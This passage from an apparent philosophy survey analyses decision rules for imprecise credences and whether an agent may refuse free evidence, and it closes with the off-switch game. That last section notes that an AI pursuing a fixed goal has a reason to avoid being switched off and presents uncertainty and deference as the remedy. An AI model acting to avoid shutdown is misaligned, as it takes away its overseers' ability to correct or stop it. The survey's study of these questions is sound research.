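A sophisticated chooser who follows Γ-maximin can predict that it will decline the bet whichever urn is named. A chooser who follows maximality can't predict this, because the rule permits both betting and declining after each name. Bradley and Steele say that earlier work had not made clear how to reason backwards from a choice that could go either way, and they propose a method.

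In the committee described earlier, Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Both foresee that they will disagree about the bet once they hear a name, and neither knows who will prevail. So when Mrs Black considers whether to hear the name, she has to allow for every way the disagreement might end.

| What the committee does after learning | Worth to Mrs Black | Worth to Mr White |
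|---|---|---|
| Bets after either name | 1 | 1 |
| Declines after either name | 0 | 0 |
| Bets only after "X" | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bets only after "Y" | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Mrs Black therefore assigns learning the set of expected utilities {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}. Mr White assigns it the same set, but the behaviour that is worth 1.5 to him is worth −0.5 to her.

In general, let Cₖ be the set of options that the rule permits after the answer Eₖ. Under a function p, the value of learning is the set of every total that the agent could reach by taking one permitted option after each answer:

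EUₚ(learn) = {Σₖ p(Eₖ) Eₚ(fₖ | Eₖ) : fₖ ∈ Cₖ for each k}.

Maximality compares single numbers, so Bradley and Steele have to extend it to sets. In their version, an option g excludes an option f only if the lowest value of g is above the highest value of f under every function in the credal set:

inf EUₚ(g) > sup EUₚ(f) for every p in P.

This is ordinary maximality when each option has one value under each function. When an option has several values under a function, the comparison works like interval dominance, but within each function separately. Bradley and Steele choose the most permissive plausible treatment at each step. They argue that if even this version required an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, every stricter rule would too, which would be a very serious objection to imprecise credences.

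In the urn case, not learning is worth 1 to both committee members. Some of Mrs Black's values for learning are above 1 and others below, so neither choice excludes the other, and the agent may learn or not.

### Why maximality always permits learning

The proof applies Good's theorem to one function at a time. Take any function p in the credal set.

1. For each answer Eₖ, let aₖ(p) be the option with the highest expected utility under p once the agent has learned Eₖ.
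2. After Eₖ, maximality permits aₖ(p), because no other option is better under p. The same holds for every function in the set, so the permitted options include the favourite of each one: Cₖ ⊇ {aₖ(p) : p ∈ P}.
3. One of the values in EUₚ(learn) is therefore the value of taking aₖ(p) after each answer. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of the best option without learning.
4. So under p, the highest value of learning is at least the value of not learning. Not learning could exclude learning only by beating it under every function, and it doesn't do so under any.

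The accepted manuscript prints the inclusion sign in step 2 the wrong way round, although its prose describes the relation correctly. The direction matters because the proof still holds if Cₖ contains options that are not best under any function, as when maximality permitted slow storage, but it can fail if Cₖ omits an option that is best under some function. Γ-maximin permits only declining after "X", so Cₖ omits the bet that Mrs Black would make, and step 3 no longer follows.

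E-admissibility passes the same test, because it permits each aₖ(p), which is best under some function. Bradley and Steele note that Levi's rule also always permits learning.

### How much the agent may pay

If the agent must pay a fee δ to avoid learning, refusing is worth 1 − δ under every function. Learning rules out refusing only if, under every function, the lowest value of learning is above 1 − δ. Mrs Black's lowest value is −0.5, so the agent may pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing the name of an urn. Bradley and Steele give this limit in a footnote. E-admissibility sets the same limit because there are only two options.

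The permission is odd, because the bet is worth only 1. An agent that pays 1.4 and then bets has an expected utility of −0.4 under every function in its credal set. It could have learned the name, declined the bet and been certain of getting 0. Γ-maximin requires the agent to pay, but never more than 1.

The limit depends on how much the agent knows about the urns. Suppose the share of black marbles in X lies between 1 − m and m. If m is above 0.75, the limit is 2m − 0.5. An agent that knows each urn has between two and eight black marbles, so m is 0.8, may pay up to 1.1. As m falls towards 0.75, the limit falls towards 1. Below 0.75 it drops to zero, because betting is then the only permitted choice after either name.

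A permissive rule can permit an agent to pay to refuse free evidence only if some answer would leave the agent with more than one permitted option. If every answer left exactly one, that option would be best under every probability function in the agent's set, so under each function learning would be worth at least as much as not learning. Any fee for refusing would then make refusal worse under every function. Imprecision alone, whether before or after the evidence arrives, is therefore not enough to make a paid refusal permissible.

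### What the agent expects of itself

The limit of 1.5 comes from both maximality and the possibility, which Mrs Black can't dismiss, that the committee will do the opposite of what she would do after both names. Different expectations about the later choice give very different results.

Suppose the agent expects to toss a fair coin between betting and declining after it hears a name. Under a function that puts the share of black in X at b, learning is worth

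0.5 × [0.5 × (4b − 1) + 0.5 × (3 − 4b)] = 0.5,

whatever b is. Not learning is worth 1. Maximality now excludes learning, and it requires the agent to pay any fee below 0.5 to avoid it. More generally, if the agent expects to bet with probability q after either name, learning is worth q under every function, so maximality permits free learning only if q is 1.

An agent might also choose among its permitted options with a worst-case test, such as Levi's security test. It would then decline after learning either name. If it foresees this, learning is worth 0, and the agent must pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning, as it would under Γ-maximin.

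These cases don't refute the theorem, because Bradley and Steele assume that the agent knows only which later options its rule permits. But this is a substantial assumption, since something other than the rule determines which permitted option the agent takes, and an agent that has observed its past choices may well have learned what that is. The theorem is then a weaker guarantee that learning is permitted than it appears, at least for an agent that predicts its later choices and can't commit itself to any of them.

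### Choosing a whole plan

In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) distinguish two ways of solving a problem with several decisions. An agent can settle all its later choices at the start (the normal form) or settle each choice when it gets there (the extensive form). An agent that maximises expected utility under a single probability function does equally well either way, but agents that follow other rules may not.

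In the urn case with a fee, an agent making a plan-level choice compares six plans. It can learn and then follow any of the four policies in the committee's table, or it can pay and then either bet or decline. "Learn, then bet whichever name comes up" is worth 1 under every function, while "pay, then bet" is worth 1 − δ. Any positive fee therefore rules out paying.

The argument works for any decision problem. Let f be whatever the agent would do after paying δ to stay ignorant. Under each probability function p in the agent's credal set, paying and then doing f is worth Eₚ(f) − δ, while learning the answer and doing f regardless is worth Eₚ(f). The second plan is better by δ under every p, so maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin all rule out paying to refuse the evidence.

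If refusing carries no penalty, the plan "skip the evidence, then bet" is worth 1 under every probability function. When each urn is half black, no plan is worth more than 1, so no other plan beats this one under every function. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore still permit the agent to skip the evidence.

The permission to pay to avoid evidence depends on how the agent treats its later choices, while the permission to skip free evidence holds either way. Bradley and Steele treat learning as a single option with several possible values, so learning rules out a paid refusal only if every way of acting afterwards would beat the refusal. In plan-level choice, each way of acting afterwards is a separate option, and the refusal is ruled out if any one of them beats it.

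| Rule | How the agent treats later choices | Skipping at no cost | Paying to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Predicts them | Required | Required, for any fee below 1 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Predicts them, as Bradley and Steele propose | Permitted | Permitted, up to 1.5 |
| Any of the three | Fixes them in a plan | Permitted | Excluded |

This works only if the agent can plan to ignore the answer. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that the value of information under Γ-maximin is never negative if the agent's plans include doing the same thing whatever it learns. He also gives an example in which the agent lacks that plan. One action always yields 0, and another yields 1 if a signal matches a hidden state and −1 if it doesn't. The credal set has two members, one on which the signal always matches and one on which it never does.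 Without the signal, the agent can guarantee 0 by taking the safe action. If it sees the signal and must let it change what it does, the best it can guarantee is −0.5.

A sophisticated chooser will object that a plan is useless if the agent won't carry it out. This objection has force against Γ-maximin, which requires the agent to decline after either name, whatever it planned. Maximality permits the agent to bet after either name, so it can follow the plan without breaking its decision rule. It only has to remember the plan and stick to it.

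This also holds outside the urn example. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, study a procedure that starts from the last decisions, discards the partial plans that the decision rule excludes there, and carries the rest back to the start. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the procedure always leaves the same plans as comparing all complete plans at once, but under Γ-maximin and interval dominance it may not. A plan that maximality or E-admissibility permits at the outset therefore never includes a choice that the same rule would forbid when the agent reaches it.

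The reverse is not true, because a series of permitted choices can add up to a plan that the rule excludes. The agent may decline the bet after either name, but declining after both is worth 0 under every function, when the agent could have had 1. Plan-level choice permits betting after both names, only after "X", or only after "Y". A rule that works one step at a time can't permit exactly these three plans, because it would have to permit both betting and declining after each name, which also permits declining after both. Huntley and Troffaes use a small decision tree with the same structure to show that some sets of plans have no step-by-step equivalent. They also show that a rule can make plans and later choices match completely only if it ranks all the options, which permissive rules do not.

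### An exact test for acting without inquiry

When the agent chooses between whole plans, the definition of E-admissibility gives an exact test for whether it may act without inquiring first. Let c be the cost of inquiry in units of utility. For each function p in the credal set, define:

V₀(p) = max Eₚ(f) over the options f, the value of the best option without inquiry

V₁(p) = Σₖ p(Eₖ) × max Eₚ(f | Eₖ), the value of the best plan with inquiry, before subtracting the cost

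VOI(p) = V₁(p) − V₀(p), the value of information.

E-admissibility permits a plan if it is best under at least one function. Under p, the best plan that acts at once is worth V₀(p), and the best plan that inquires is worth V₁(p) − c. A plan that acts at once can therefore be best under p only if V₀(p) ≥ V₁(p) − c, which is the same as VOI(p) ≤ c. Conversely, if VOI(p) ≤ c, then taking the best option under p at once is at least as good under p as any other plan. So:

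E-admissibility permits acting without inquiry if and only if VOI(p) ≤ c for at least one p in P.

By the same reasoning, the rule permits inquiry if and only if VOI(p) ≥ c for at least one p. A fee for refusing inquiry is a negative cost of inquiry, so c < 0. By Good's theorem, VOI(p) is never negative, so no p can then meet the condition for refusing, VOI(p) ≤ c. This also explains why E-admissible plans never include a paid refusal.

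In the urn case, the value of information depends on b, the share of black marbles in X:

- If b is below 0.25, it is 0.5 − 2b.
- If b is between 0.25 and 0.75, it is 0.
- If b is above 0.75, it is 2b − 1.5.

It runs from 0 to 0.5. The functions in the middle range make it permissible for the agent to bet without hearing the urn's name. On those functions, the agent would bet whichever name it heard, so the name makes no difference to its choice.

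If the credal set contained only Mrs Black's and Mr White's functions, the value of information would be 0.5 under both. E-admissibility would then require the agent to learn unless learning cost at least 0.5. Maximality would still permit the agent to skip learning, because no plan for using the information is worth more than 1 under both functions. Betting only after "X" is worth more than 1 to Mrs Black but less to Mr White, the reverse is true of betting only after "Y", and neither of the remaining plans is worth more than 1 to either of them. Under maximality, then, the agent may act without inquiry if some function in the set has VOI(p) ≤ c, but may also be permitted to do so when none does.

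The test can also remove the permission altogether. For example, the assistant's credence that its principal wants the drafts gone runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the colleague guesses right 80 per cent of the time. Doing what the colleague suggests is worth 8 under every credence function. Acting at once is worth between 5 and 7, depending on the function, so the value of information runs from 1 to 3. If listening is free, both E-admissibility and maximality require the assistant to listen, even though its credence is imprecise.

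Permission to act at once may also cover only some options. Suppose the assistant's credence runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and listening lowers its utility by 1.5. Only functions that put the credence at 0.35 or below pass the test, and keeping the drafts is best under all of them. So without listening to the colleague, the assistant may keep the drafts but not delete them.

### When inquiry has a price

Imprecision turns the single price at which inquiry stops being worthwhile into a range of prices. Huntley and Troffaes work this out for a walker in the Lake District who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast. Taking a waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Leaving it behind is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The probability that the newspaper will forecast rain is 0.6. The chance of rain is 0.7 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a dry one. With these precise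 probabilities, the walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2.

They then give this probability function a weight of 0.9 and let the other 0.1 follow any distribution. After either forecast, the walker's only permitted choice is still to follow the paper's advice. But maximality now requires buying the paper only if it costs less than 0.58. Between 0.58 and 1.58, the walker may buy it or do without, and above 1.58 the walker must not buy it.

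The lower boundary, 0.58, is the lowest value of information in the credal set, as the test predicts. The upper boundary, 1.58, is above the highest value, 1.33, which the paper has when the unknown tenth is split evenly between correct forecasts of rain and correct forecasts of dry weather. E-admissibility therefore excludes buying the paper at any price above 1.33. Maximality still permits buying it between 1.33 and 1.58, because neither taking the waterproof nor leaving it behind is better than buying the paper under every probability function. If the walker could commit to a coin toss between those two options, maximality would also exclude buying the paper above 1.33.

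### The range of information values

In a closely related calculation for medical decision-making, Iskandar computes the value of information under each probability function in a credal set and compares the resulting range with a threshold for funding research. If the whole range is above the threshold, the research is worthwhile on every function, but if the range straddles it, whether the research is worthwhile depends on which function one assumes.

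Iskandar presents the range as a check on how much a conclusion depends on the choice of probabilities, not as a decision rule. But if the threshold is the cost of inquiry and the agent chooses between plans by E-admissibility, the range determines what the agent may do. The agent must inquire if the cost is below the range, may either inquire or not if it is within the range, and must not inquire if it is above the range.

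His worked example compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a drug that reduces them. The value of perfect information per patient is about £329 under a reference function, but it ranges from £84 to £514 across the credal set. If perfect information cost £250 per patient, an analyst using only the reference function would judge it worth buying, while E-admissibility would permit buying it but not require it. E-admissibility would require buying it at £50 and forbid buying it at £800.

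Iskandar proves that for perfect information, the lowest value always occurs at an extreme point of a closed, convex and bounded credal set, meaning a function that is not an average of others in the set. In the chemotherapy example, he therefore needs to check only the twelve functions from which he built the set. For partial information, the lowest value can occur elsewhere. The name of the urn is partial information because it doesn't reveal the marble's colour, and its value is 0.5 at both ends of the credal set and 0 in the middle. Someone who checked only Mrs Black's and Mr White's functions would wrongly conclude that E-admissibility requires the agent to learn the name.

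For an agent that follows Γ-maximin, the value of information can fall outside the range of its values under the individual probability functions. Iskandar gives an example with two states and two actions. One action pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and the credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Under any single function, learning the state is worth at most 1. Under Γ-maximin it is worth 2, because the agent can guarantee only −1 without the information and is certain of 1 with it. The worst cases with and without the information involve different functions, so the difference between them can exceed the value of information under any one function.

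In this example, maximality also permits the agent to pay up to 2 to learn the state, because each action is worth −1 under some function and so can't exclude any plan that is worth at least −1 under every function. E-admissibility permits a payment of at most 1. If the agent can bind itself to the result of a fair coin toss between the two actions, it can guarantee an expected utility of 0 without any information. The value of learning the state under Γ-maximin and the most that maximality permits the agent to pay then both fall to 1.

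## Whether it is irrational to be permitted to refuse evidence

Bradley and Steele present the trouble with free evidence as three claims that can't all be true:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- A rational agent may have imprecise credences.
- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise credences sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

Three claims conflict: imprecise credences can be rational, every plausible decision rule for an agent with such credences lets it pay to stay ignorant, and paying to stay ignorant is irrational. Bradley and Steele weaken the claim that paying is irrational. Others give up imprecise credences or look for a decision rule that never permits the payment.

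### Is it always irrational to pay?

Bradley and Steele think so because a sensible person who expected new evidence to be useless would simply ignore it, so paying to avoid it would seem to gain them nothing. Yet even an agent with one probability function sometimes has reason to refuse free evidence. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* discusses a clock with one hand and no markings, an example adapted from Timothy Williamson. The hand points in one of four equally likely directions, numbered 1 to 4. Someone who looks from a distance can tell only that it points in its true direction or one of the two next to it. Before or after looking, they may bet that the number is even or odd, winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong.

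Without looking, the agent declines both bets because each has an expected value of −0.1. If the hand points at 1, looking leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The agent loses in the same way at every other position, so anyone who will update like this should refuse to look.

*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes inquiries that are bound to make an agent more confident of something. Someone is 99 per cent confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. They know that at least one of these is true, and that the wall will look red and smell of sandalwood in any case. Suppose that if the wall is red, they learn this by looking, but if the colour is a trick of the light, they get neither that fact nor any warning, and that smell works the same way. Their confidence will then rise to 100 per cent or about 99.5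 per cent, whatever the wall is like.

Both examples depend on evidence that doesn't form a partition. The person looking at the clock can't tell exactly which evidence they have. If they could, they could work out where the hand was pointing. We can exclude both examples by restricting the claim to agents that will learn exactly one member of a partition and are certain to update by conditioning. The agent with the two urns hears one of two names and knows which, so its evidence does form a partition. The urn case is still a counterexample to the restricted claim.

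Bradley and Steele propose instead that a rule should never make refusing free evidence the only permitted choice. On their account, maximality and E-admissibility meet this standard, but Γ-maximin doesn't. Their principle is equivalent to the original for an agent that ranks all its options, because if refusing isn't better than learning, learning is at least as good. The two principles differ only for agents with incomplete rankings, so we can't use intuitions about precise agents to determine which one we believed all along.

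This is a fair point about rankings, but the original claim was compelling mainly because paying to avoid evidence is a waste. An agent that pays not to hear the name of an urn and then bets is worse off by the fee, under every function in its credal set, than if it had listened and bet anyway. The rule that allowed this satisfies the weaker principle. But a rule can be bad because it permits waste, even if it never requires it, just as a trustee's rulebook would be bad if it sometimes allowed him to waste his client's money.

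The weaker principle also isn't safe for every agent that follows maximality. As the urn case showed, an agent that expects to settle its later indecision by tossing a coin may have to pay. The principle better defends skipping evidence at no cost. If the agent would otherwise have listened and then bet whatever it heard, skipping loses nothing under any function and so isn't wasteful.

### Is this a reason to have precise credences?

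Someone who is convinced that paying is irrational could give up imprecise credences instead. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, of the view that "Ellsberg choices" are rational points this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's best-known kind of example, people would rather bet on a colour from an urn with a known half-and-half mix than on either colour from an urn with an unknown mix. No single probability function can explain this preference if people maximise expected utility.

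Economists built models that add an aversion to unknown probabilities and relax Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that an agent who would prefer f to g whether or not some event occurs should prefer f before finding out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that treating Ellsberg choices as rational means accepting that agents may rationally respond to irrelevant sunk costs and avoid information, which most economists would consider absurd. Other economists disputed their examples and proposed different ways of handling new information.

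The objection is strongest against rules like Γ-maximin, which can require an agent to pay, and weaker against maximality, which makes payment optional.

The objection about refusing evidence is also an objection to a way of choosing, whereas the main argument for imprecise credences is about evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes Walley's view that when evidence is thin, probability models should be imprecise "to reflect the lack of information". Elga rejects imprecise credences because an imprecise agent may turn down a certain pair of bets one after the other, and Carr (2019) disputes the argument from thin evidence directly. But the agent learns nothing about how many black marbles are in urn X from what it would lose by avoiding information.

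The agent can also avoid paying without giving up the credal set, by picking one function from the set, updating it on whatever the agent learns, and using it to guide every choice. Good's theorem applies to that function, so the agent never pays to avoid free evidence. Each choice is also E-admissible, because the updated function is always in the current credal set. The agent's credences are still imprecise, since the agent doesn't think its evidence favours the function it picked.

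A defender of precise credences will ask what the rest of the set of credence functions is for, if it never affects what the agent does. One answer is that the set shows which other choices the same evidence would have allowed. That matters when judging the agent or comparing it with another, but it doesn't help the agent choose.

### Do all plausible rules permit the payment?

Bradley and Steele think that no rule does better than maximality. Their reason is that a theory that departs from expected utility but keeps a complete ranking has to give up independence, and so can require an agent to pay to refuse evidence.

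This is a good argument for preferring maximality to Γ-maximin. It doesn't prove that every rule without a complete ranking permits the payment, and the agent guided by one function never pays. That agent has to remember which function it picked, whereas Bradley and Steele's rules depend only on the agent's current options and credences. Bradley and Steele also assume that the agent is a sophisticated chooser and updates by generalised conditioning. Most attempts to avoid the puzzle give up one of these assumptions.

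Ye gives up sophisticated choice and instead considers an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan was best by its own standards before the evidence arrived. Under Ye's principle, such an agent should prefer more informative evidence to less when both are free. Acting at once counts as the least informative case.

To define "more informative", let σ(e | ω) be the probability that a source gives the result e in state ω. The source σ is at least as informative as another source σ′ if adding noise to the results of σ reproduces σ′:

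σ′(e′ | ω) = Σ g(e′ | e) σ(e | ω), summing over the results e,

where the noise g doesn't depend on the state. A weather forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time is more informative than one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose someone wants to carry an umbrella on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry days, as they would by following the worse forecast. They can get the same pattern from the better forecast by following it with a probability of 7/8 and otherwise doing the opposite, because 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. But no way of using the worse forecast would give them an umbrella on 90 per cent of wet days and only 10 per cent of dry days.

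Ye proves the general result, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. An agent with the more informative source can follow every pattern of behaviour available with the less informative one, and in some decision problems it can follow others too. The extra patterns can't harm an agent that is sure to follow the best one.

The principle doesn't require precise credences. For rules that permit several options, Ye requires only the Chernoff condition, under which an option permitted from a large menu is also permitted from any smaller menu that contains it. Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy this. But a permissive rule might not leave the agent with a single best plan. In the urn case, one of the plans permitted at the start is to bet only after "X". That plan is worth −0.5 to Mr White, who would have had 1 if the committee hadn't listened. An agent can therefore follow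 a permitted plan and do worse, according to some of its probability functions, than if it had never learned anything.

For permissive rules, Ye's principle can't mean that learning is at least as good under every probability function. The weaker claim that learning takes no plan away still holds, but it rules out only paying to refuse evidence.

Ye leaves open whether a rational agent should keep to its plans. Critics object that keeping to a plan sometimes means choosing against one's later preferences, but an agent never has to do this to carry out a plan that maximality permits.

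### The painted coin

Another approach is to examine whether an agent that expects its credences to dilate can still trust its later credences. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) discusses a puzzle that Roger White published in 2010. Jack has a coin that the agent knows is fair. Jack knows whether some statement A is true, but the agent knows nothing about A. Jack paints over both faces of the coin, then writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Then he tosses the coin in front of the agent.

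Before the toss, the agent's credence in heads is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands with "A" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if A is true. Each function in the credal set treats A as independent of which face lands up, so:

p(heads | "A" is up) = p("A" is up | A) × p(A) / p("A" is up) = p(A).

The agent's credence in heads becomes p(A) if "A" lands facing up and 1 − p(A) if "not A" does. Since the agent knows nothing about A, either value could be anything between 0 and 1, so the credence dilates whichever side lands facing up.

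White uses the example and a reflection principle to argue against imprecise credences. On the version at issue, if an agent supposes that its later credence in heads will have a certain value or range, its credence in heads on that supposition should be the same. A precise agent satisfies this principle if it updates by conditioning on a partition. The agent watching the painted coin is certain that its credence in heads will range from 0 to 1. The principle therefore requires its credence to range from 0 to 1 already, even though the agent knows the coin is fair.

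In separate work on imprecise credences from 2023, Das traces the conflict over free evidence to failures of this general kind. He calls an inquiry unreflective if the agent updates its beliefs by a rule that violates a weak reflection principle. In such an inquiry, norms that judge each choice by the agent's attitudes at that moment can make it irrational to gather and use free evidence. Das proposes a norm that spans more than one moment, under which gathering and using free evidence remains rational even in such inquiries.

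Ye describes this as restricting the value of evidence to agents that follow a particular decision rule, so an agent that applies maximality one choice at a time is not protected. Critics also ask why a resolute agent should be bound by anything besides its current credences and options, and the same question applies to a norm that spans several moments.

### Trusting a better-informed self

Molinari rejects White's reflection principle and looks for a better account of what it is to trust an expert. He calls this trust deference, but it concerns what the agent should believe, and nobody else takes over the choice. His account uses gambles. Call a gamble X desirable under a credal set if it has positive expected utility under every function in the set. Let P be the agent's present credal set and R the one it will have after learning. Molinari's stronger condition, Strong Total Trust, is:

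Eₚ(X | X is desirable under R) > 0 for every p in P,

for every gamble X that might turn out to be desirable under R. In other words, on the supposition that its better-informed self would want a gamble, the agent wants it too. A weaker version requires only that, on the same supposition, the agent doesn't want to take the other side of the gamble.

Molinari proves that an agent that updates by generalised conditioning always satisfies the stronger condition. Suppose X would be desirable after some of the possible answers. Every function in the credal set gives X positive expected utility after each of those answers, so it also does so conditional on one of them arriving. The proof requires a partition, a finite set of possibilities and a credal set in which every function gives every possibility positive probability. The last requirement excludes Mrs Black and Mr White, who each rule something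 out completely, but functions very close to theirs would raise the same problem.

An agent can therefore trust its later self even when its credences will dilate. But the condition doesn't cover the bets that caused the trouble. In Molinari's version of the coin case, the agent may bet on heads, winning $100 or losing $90. The bet is worth $5 before the toss. Afterwards its expected value could be almost anything from −$90 to $100, so neither it nor the opposite bet will be desirable, whichever face lands up. Strong Total Trust then requires nothing, and as Molinari acknowledges, maximality may still permit the agent to pay to avoid seeing the toss.

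Molinari also restates the condition as a choice between an option f and a box. The box contains g if the agent's better-informed self would strictly prefer g to f, and otherwise it contains f. An agent that satisfies Strong Total Trust strictly prefers the box to f, as long as there is some chance that the box contains g.

This suggests a habit that would solve the payment problem for maximality. The agent does what it would have done without the evidence, unless another option turns out to be better under every function. In the urn case it would bet no matter which name it heard, so listening would be worth 1 and it would have no reason to pay. The habit also works with more than two options, if the agent switches only to permitted options that beat its original choice under every function. Then learning can never lower its expected utility under any function in the set.

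E-admissibility may forbid the agent's original choice even when no single alternative is better under every probability function in the credal set. It can also depend on differences between credal sets that make exactly the same gambles desirable. Molinari leaves open whether a condition like his can give useful results for choices among more than two options.

A more demanding alternative, Identity Reflection, requires an agent that learns an expert's exact credal set to adopt the entire set. Agents that update by generalised conditioning also satisfy this principle. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) worries that such a principle is hard to use because it starts from very strong hypotheses about everything the expert thinks. Molinari answers that it also has consequences for single gambles, because it implies Strong Total Trust.

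He has a different complaint, that Identity Reflection never lets an agent trust an expert who might not be certain of being the expert. Suppose there are three possibilities and three scientists, each of whom gives a different possibility a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The agent wants to trust whichever scientist is the most accurate. If the agent learns that this scientist gives the first possibility 0.8, it can work out that the first possibility is true and should be certain of it, but Identity Reflection would require it to be only 80 per cent confident. Strong Total Trust lets the agent trust the scientist without this contradiction.

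### Is dilation a fault?

White treats the painted coin case as evidence against imprecise credences. Joyce replies that the agent's two possible later states of belief differ, even though the interval for heads is the same in both. A function that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "A" gives it 0.1 after "not A". The agent therefore can't argue that it should adopt a state of belief now because it will end up in that state whatever happens.

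Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that examples of this kind are surprising even without imprecise credences. An agent with a precise credence of 0.9 in A would also start with a credence of 1/2 in heads. If it then saw the coin land with "A" facing up, its credence in heads would rise to 0.9, even though it knows the coin is fair and learned nothing about A from the toss. This follows from how Jack labelled the coin. An agent with many credences in A reasons the same way for each one.

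Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that an agent's credence in a proposition can't dilate on evidence the agent knows to be independent of it. In the coin case, the agent knows that A is independent of which face lands up. It doesn't know that heads is independent of the visible face, because that holds only under functions that give A a probability of exactly 1/2. Assuming this independence would prevent the dilation, but it would also give the agent a precise credence in A, which it knows nothing about.

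These replies make dilation seem a reasonable response to evidence whose bearing on the question is unknown, but they don't show that it is reasonable to pay to avoid that evidence. The two issues are more separate than the literature sometimes suggests. A small change to the urns gives a problem case without dilation, although Bradley and Steele say that such cases apparently all involve it.

Suppose urn Y holds only black marbles and urn X holds an unknown mix. A fair coin still selects the urn, and the bet still wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. The agent's initial credence in black runs from 0.5 to 1, so the bet has an expected value of at least 1 and the agent would take it. If the agent hears "Y", it is certain of black, so its credence hasn't dilated. If it hears "X", its credence runs from 0 to 1, and maximality permits it to bet or decline.

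Betting without learning is worth 3 under the function on which X is also entirely black. Learning may be worth only 1.5, since the agent might decline the bet after hearing "X". On Bradley and Steele's version of maximality, the agent may therefore pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing the name. This problem can arise even if the agent would be undecided after only one of the possible answers.

### Would another way of updating help?

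If the agent's credence in black stayed at 0.5 in the original urn case, the agent would bet after hearing either name and would have no reason to pay. Several alternatives to generalised conditioning might seem to keep the credence at 0.5. One conditions every function and also discards those that made the evidence improbable. This gives the same result as generalised conditioning in the urn case, because every function gave each name a probability of 0.5 and so none is discarded.

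Another option is to stipulate that the credence in black stays at 0.5. But suppose the credal set still contains a function on which nine tenths of the marbles in X are black. After the agent hears "X", that function would have to assign black a probability of 0.5, even though on the same function the marble is drawn fairly from an urn that is nine-tenths black. The agent could avoid this contradiction by discarding every function on which the expected share of black marbles in X isn't one half, but it would then have formed a definite opinion about the urn's contents from the result of a coin toss.

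The assistant could also ignore the name altogether, as Grünwald and Halpern's doctor does well to ignore the patient's address. As a general rule, though, this would discard far too much good evidence, such as the guesses of the colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time. The assistant would therefore need a further rule for deciding what to ignore.

Gong and Meng warn that the competing updating rules for imprecise models often lead to incompatible inferences. Besides dilation, they discuss contraction, in which a credence becomes more precise whichever answer the agent gets, and sure loss, in which bets the agent accepts before and after seeing the evidence together guarantee a loss. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon generalised conditioning.

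The all-black urn case is another reason to doubt that a new updating rule would be enough. A rule designed only to prevent dilation would not change that case. A rule that also removed the agent's indecision after "X" would have to give the agent an opinion about an urn it has no evidence about, which imprecise credences were meant to avoid.

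## Asking principals who give a clear answer

The agent with the two urns gets into trouble because it can't tell from an urn's name whether to bet. A principal's answer is often more useful. If someone tells her assistant that she doesn't want a particular hotel, the assistant knows not to book it, however imprecise its credences were before. The best-known model of an agent that can check with its principal assumes that every answer is this clear. Under that assumption, imprecise credences cause much less trouble than they did with the urns, at least as long as asking has no downside.

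### The off-switch game

An agent that pursues a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to remove this reason by adjusting the agent's utility function, but at best they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make the agent unsure of its goal instead. Their robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. It doesn't know U, but it wants the human's utility to be as high as possible. It moves first and has three options:

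- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- It can stop, by switching itself off. This is worth 0.
- It can defer, by telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

In the basic version, the human is rational in the sense that she approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring is therefore worth U when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad.

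AI researchers call this kind of model an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind such games, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it ultimately learns about them from what people do.

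To see why the robot should defer, split the expected utility of acting into two parts:

gain = E[max(U, 0)], the average of U when every negative value counts as 0

loss = E[max(−U, 0)], the average size of the harm when every positive value of U counts as 0.

Acting is worth the gain minus the loss, and stopping is worth 0. Deferring is worth the whole gain, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. So deferring beats acting by the loss and beats stopping by the gain. Its advantage over the better of the two is

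Δ = min(gain, loss).

Neither number can be negative, so Δ can't be either, which is the first part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem. The second part is that Δ is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. Deferring is then the only optimal choice, even for a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of approval.

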